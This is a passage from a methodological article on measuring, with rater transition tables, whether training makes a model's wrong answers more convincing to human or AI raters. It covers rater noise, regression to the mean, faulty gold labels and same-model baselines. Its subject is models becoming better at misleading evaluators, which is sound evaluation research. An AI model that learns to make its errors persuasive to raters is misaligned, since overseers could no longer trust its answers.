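Some studies have measured how often people change their minds, although they tested preferences and similarity ratings, not verdicts on correctness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In some of the other 24 cases, the second judgment may have been a tie rather than a reversal.

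Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a five-point scale to score how similar two answers were. When they saw the same pair again, they gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and their scores changed by a third of a point on average. A small shift like this matters more in a transition table if it crosses the cut-off between approval and rejection.

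AI judges, like people, can be inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges changed about 14% of their verdicts when they compared the same answers again. The changes were concentrated in certain questions, and each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 questions.

Verdicts also depend on which raters are included. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so it would not average out. Evaluators should therefore use the same pool of raters for both models and decide which raters to exclude before comparing the verdicts.

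### Following only the answers that raters rejected

To save money, evaluators might follow up only the errors that raters caught under the earlier model. In the example with p = q = 0.5, raters reject 43 of the 86 wrong answers the first time and approve about half of those 43 the second time. The raters would seem to have become worse at catching errors, although nothing has changed. If the evaluators instead followed up the 43 wrong answers that raters first approved, the raters would reject about half of them and would seem to have improved.

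A group chosen for an extreme first result includes cases that were there partly by luck, and the luck usually doesn't repeat. This is called regression to the mean. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a probable example. Annotators scored how subjective various texts were, then rescored a selection of them. Their scores changed most on the texts where they had disagreed most the first time, and they agreed much more in the second round. Some of that improvement would be likely even if the annotators had learned nothing.

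The same thing happens with correctness. On average, two runs of Opus 4.8 in the ordinary setting of *SWE-Proof* would show about 15 fixed answers and 15 broken ones. But the model fails only about 75 of the 500 problems in each run, so rerunning just the failures would "fix" about 20% of them, while rerunning just the successes would break about 3%. Anyone who tests a new model only on questions the old one got wrong will therefore see an improvement even if the two models are equally good.

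In Table A, raters had rejected the earlier model's answers to 51 both-wrong items, and 26 of these items (51%) later gained approval. Some of them would have gained approval without any training, so this row percentage is not the chance that training made a rejected error convincing.

### When the gold label is wrong

A wrong gold label can make an improvement look like a new danger. For example, one physics problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The reference answer is √6P/18. A model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but an automatic grader marked it wrong. If a rater had rejected an earlier model's wrong formula and a rater then approved this correct one, the item would have moved from WR to CA, but the table would record WR to WA.

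In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six benchmarks. Faulty questions or reference solutions accounted for 194 of them, grading mistakes for 95, and real model errors for only 19.

Label errors distort the results more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the answers recorded as wrong. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong, and that raters approve 80% of truly correct answers and 40% of truly wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Suppose also that the two models' mistakes are unrelated and that no answer matches a faulty label. If training raises true accuracy from 50% to 70%, the false positive rate on items where both models' answers are recorded as wrong rises only from 45% to 47%. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 95%, that rate rises from 54% to 66%. The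 later model would then appear much better at misleading raters, even though only its accuracy had changed.

### A same-model table as a baseline

The most direct way to account for noise is to run and rate one unchanged model twice, independently, and build a second table from the results. For 200 questions, this takes another 200 answers and 200 verdicts if the evaluators reuse the earlier model's original answers as the first run. The later model may be more or less stable than the earlier one, so ideally it should have its own same-model table too. Adding both tables would raise the total from 400 verdicts to 800.

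Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no principled null hypothesis for the number of flips, because harmless rounding errors also cause them. A table comparing two runs of the same model instead provides an estimate of how many flips to expect without training, but only under the conditions of those runs. If the evaluators ran the earlier and later models on different hardware, they should run the same model once on each.

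The table also tests the procedure. Apart from chance, as many items should move from WR to WA as from WA to WR. If many more items gain approval than lose it in the second run, the raters may have become more lenient during the study, or they may have guessed which answers came second.

Evaluators should estimate the effect of training from the net change in approvals. Subtracting the baseline's count of newly approved answers from the real table's count gives the wrong number. Suppose all 86 both-wrong items start with a 50% chance of approval, and training makes 43 of them certain to win approval and leaves the other 43 unchanged. The same-model table would show about 21.5 newly approved answers and the real table about 32, a difference of about 11. But training made 43 answers more convincing, and the net gain in approvals is 21.5. The baseline is still useful for judging how much of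 the gross change is noise.

A same-model table does not show how much the result depends on one training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes how benchmark scores vary when only the model's random starting values or the order of its training data change, and even between neighbouring checkpoints in a single run. In a more extreme case, repeated runs by Chandna and colleagues ended up favouring different answer letters. Researchers have to repeat the training to make a claim about a training method and not just about one trained model.

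### More answers and more raters

Evaluators can identify which items are stable by asking each model the same question several times and keeping all the answers. Taking a majority vote would make the table show fewer changes, but it measures a different system from the one people use, since users normally get a single answer.

Combining answers can also hide errors, because a stable answer can still be wrong. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions where the model's choice changed when the options were reordered. Combining the model's probabilities from two opposite orders made its choice stable on about a third of these questions, but partly because the model settled on the same wrong option every time.

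With several raters per answer, evaluators can estimate *p* and *q* for each item, which they cannot do from a single verdict. Here too, they should keep the separate verdicts. When raters are evenly divided over an answer, a majority of three or five is as likely to flip as a single verdict. Averaging the verdicts works better, and in the example with 86 items, it reduces the typical chance variation in the net change from 6.6 items with one rater per answer to 3.8 with three.

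That requires three times as many verdicts. With a fixed budget, more questions usually improve an estimate of the net change more than extra raters do, because they also make the estimate depend less on which questions happened to be chosen. Extra raters are more useful for finding out which errors have become convincing. A reasonable compromise is to use one rater for most answers and several for a random sample.

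### Rechecking the labels

Experts who recheck the gold labels in the both-wrong block should not know which model wrote an answer or whether a rater approved it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* provides evidence for hiding the rater's verdict. When one reader had called a woman back for more tests, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they could not see that decision and in 33.0% if they could.

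Checking only answers marked wrong corrects grading errors in just one direction. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions where the grader had marked every attempt wrong. This can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but not wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a faulty key. Evaluators should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

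Experts' time is expensive, and sometimes no suitable expert is available. Ansari and colleagues could check only 56 of the 70 problems in one benchmark because they lacked enough experts in the right fields. Checkers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three AI models to look for wrong labels in a well-known set of human preferences. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. If evaluators have a second expert check each disputed label, they can report the result with and without the items on which the experts disagree.

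### The same rater or different raters?

Having one person judge both answers to a question removes some noise, because a strict rater is strict with both. Suppose half the raters approve 80% of wrong answers, the other half approve 20%, and training changes nothing. If different raters judged the two answers, about 21.5 of the 86 both-wrong items would move in each direction. If the same rater judged both, with no memory of the earlier verdict, about 14 would.

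People agree with themselves more than with each other, but often not by much. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.44 with their own earlier labels and about 0.32 with other people's. Some of the changes in their own labels may have been improvements, since they gained experience in between.

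The disadvantage of using the same raters both times is that they may remember the question. If they worked out the right answer the first time, training will seem to have made the errors less convincing. If they were fooled, they may approve the same conclusion again.

Radiologists face this problem when they read the same scans under two conditions. In *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) describe the standard precautions, which are to start half the readers on each condition, shuffle the cases and leave a long gap between readings. One study they cite found that 50 days was enough to remove any conscious memory of the images. Of the 68 experiments they reviewed where memory could matter, 14 showed the conditions to every reader in the same order, and the median gap was only 14 days.

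Reversing the order for half the raters cancels any advantage an answer gets from coming second, but it doesn't stop raters from repeating a verdict they remember, which would make the two models look more alike than they are. A long gap between ratings helps with both problems, but it delays the study and some raters may not return. A distinctive question about a story may also be easier to remember than one scan among many.

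For most transition tables, it is better for each rater to judge answers from both models but never see the same question twice, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. If each rater judges equal numbers of answers from each model, a lenient rater raises both approval rates by about the same amount, and a mixed model can adjust for the remaining differences. Individual items will still move between cells because different people judged them, so the gross counts stay noisy. Having the same rater judge both answers to a question makes more sense when few qualified raters are available and they can wait several weeks between the two.
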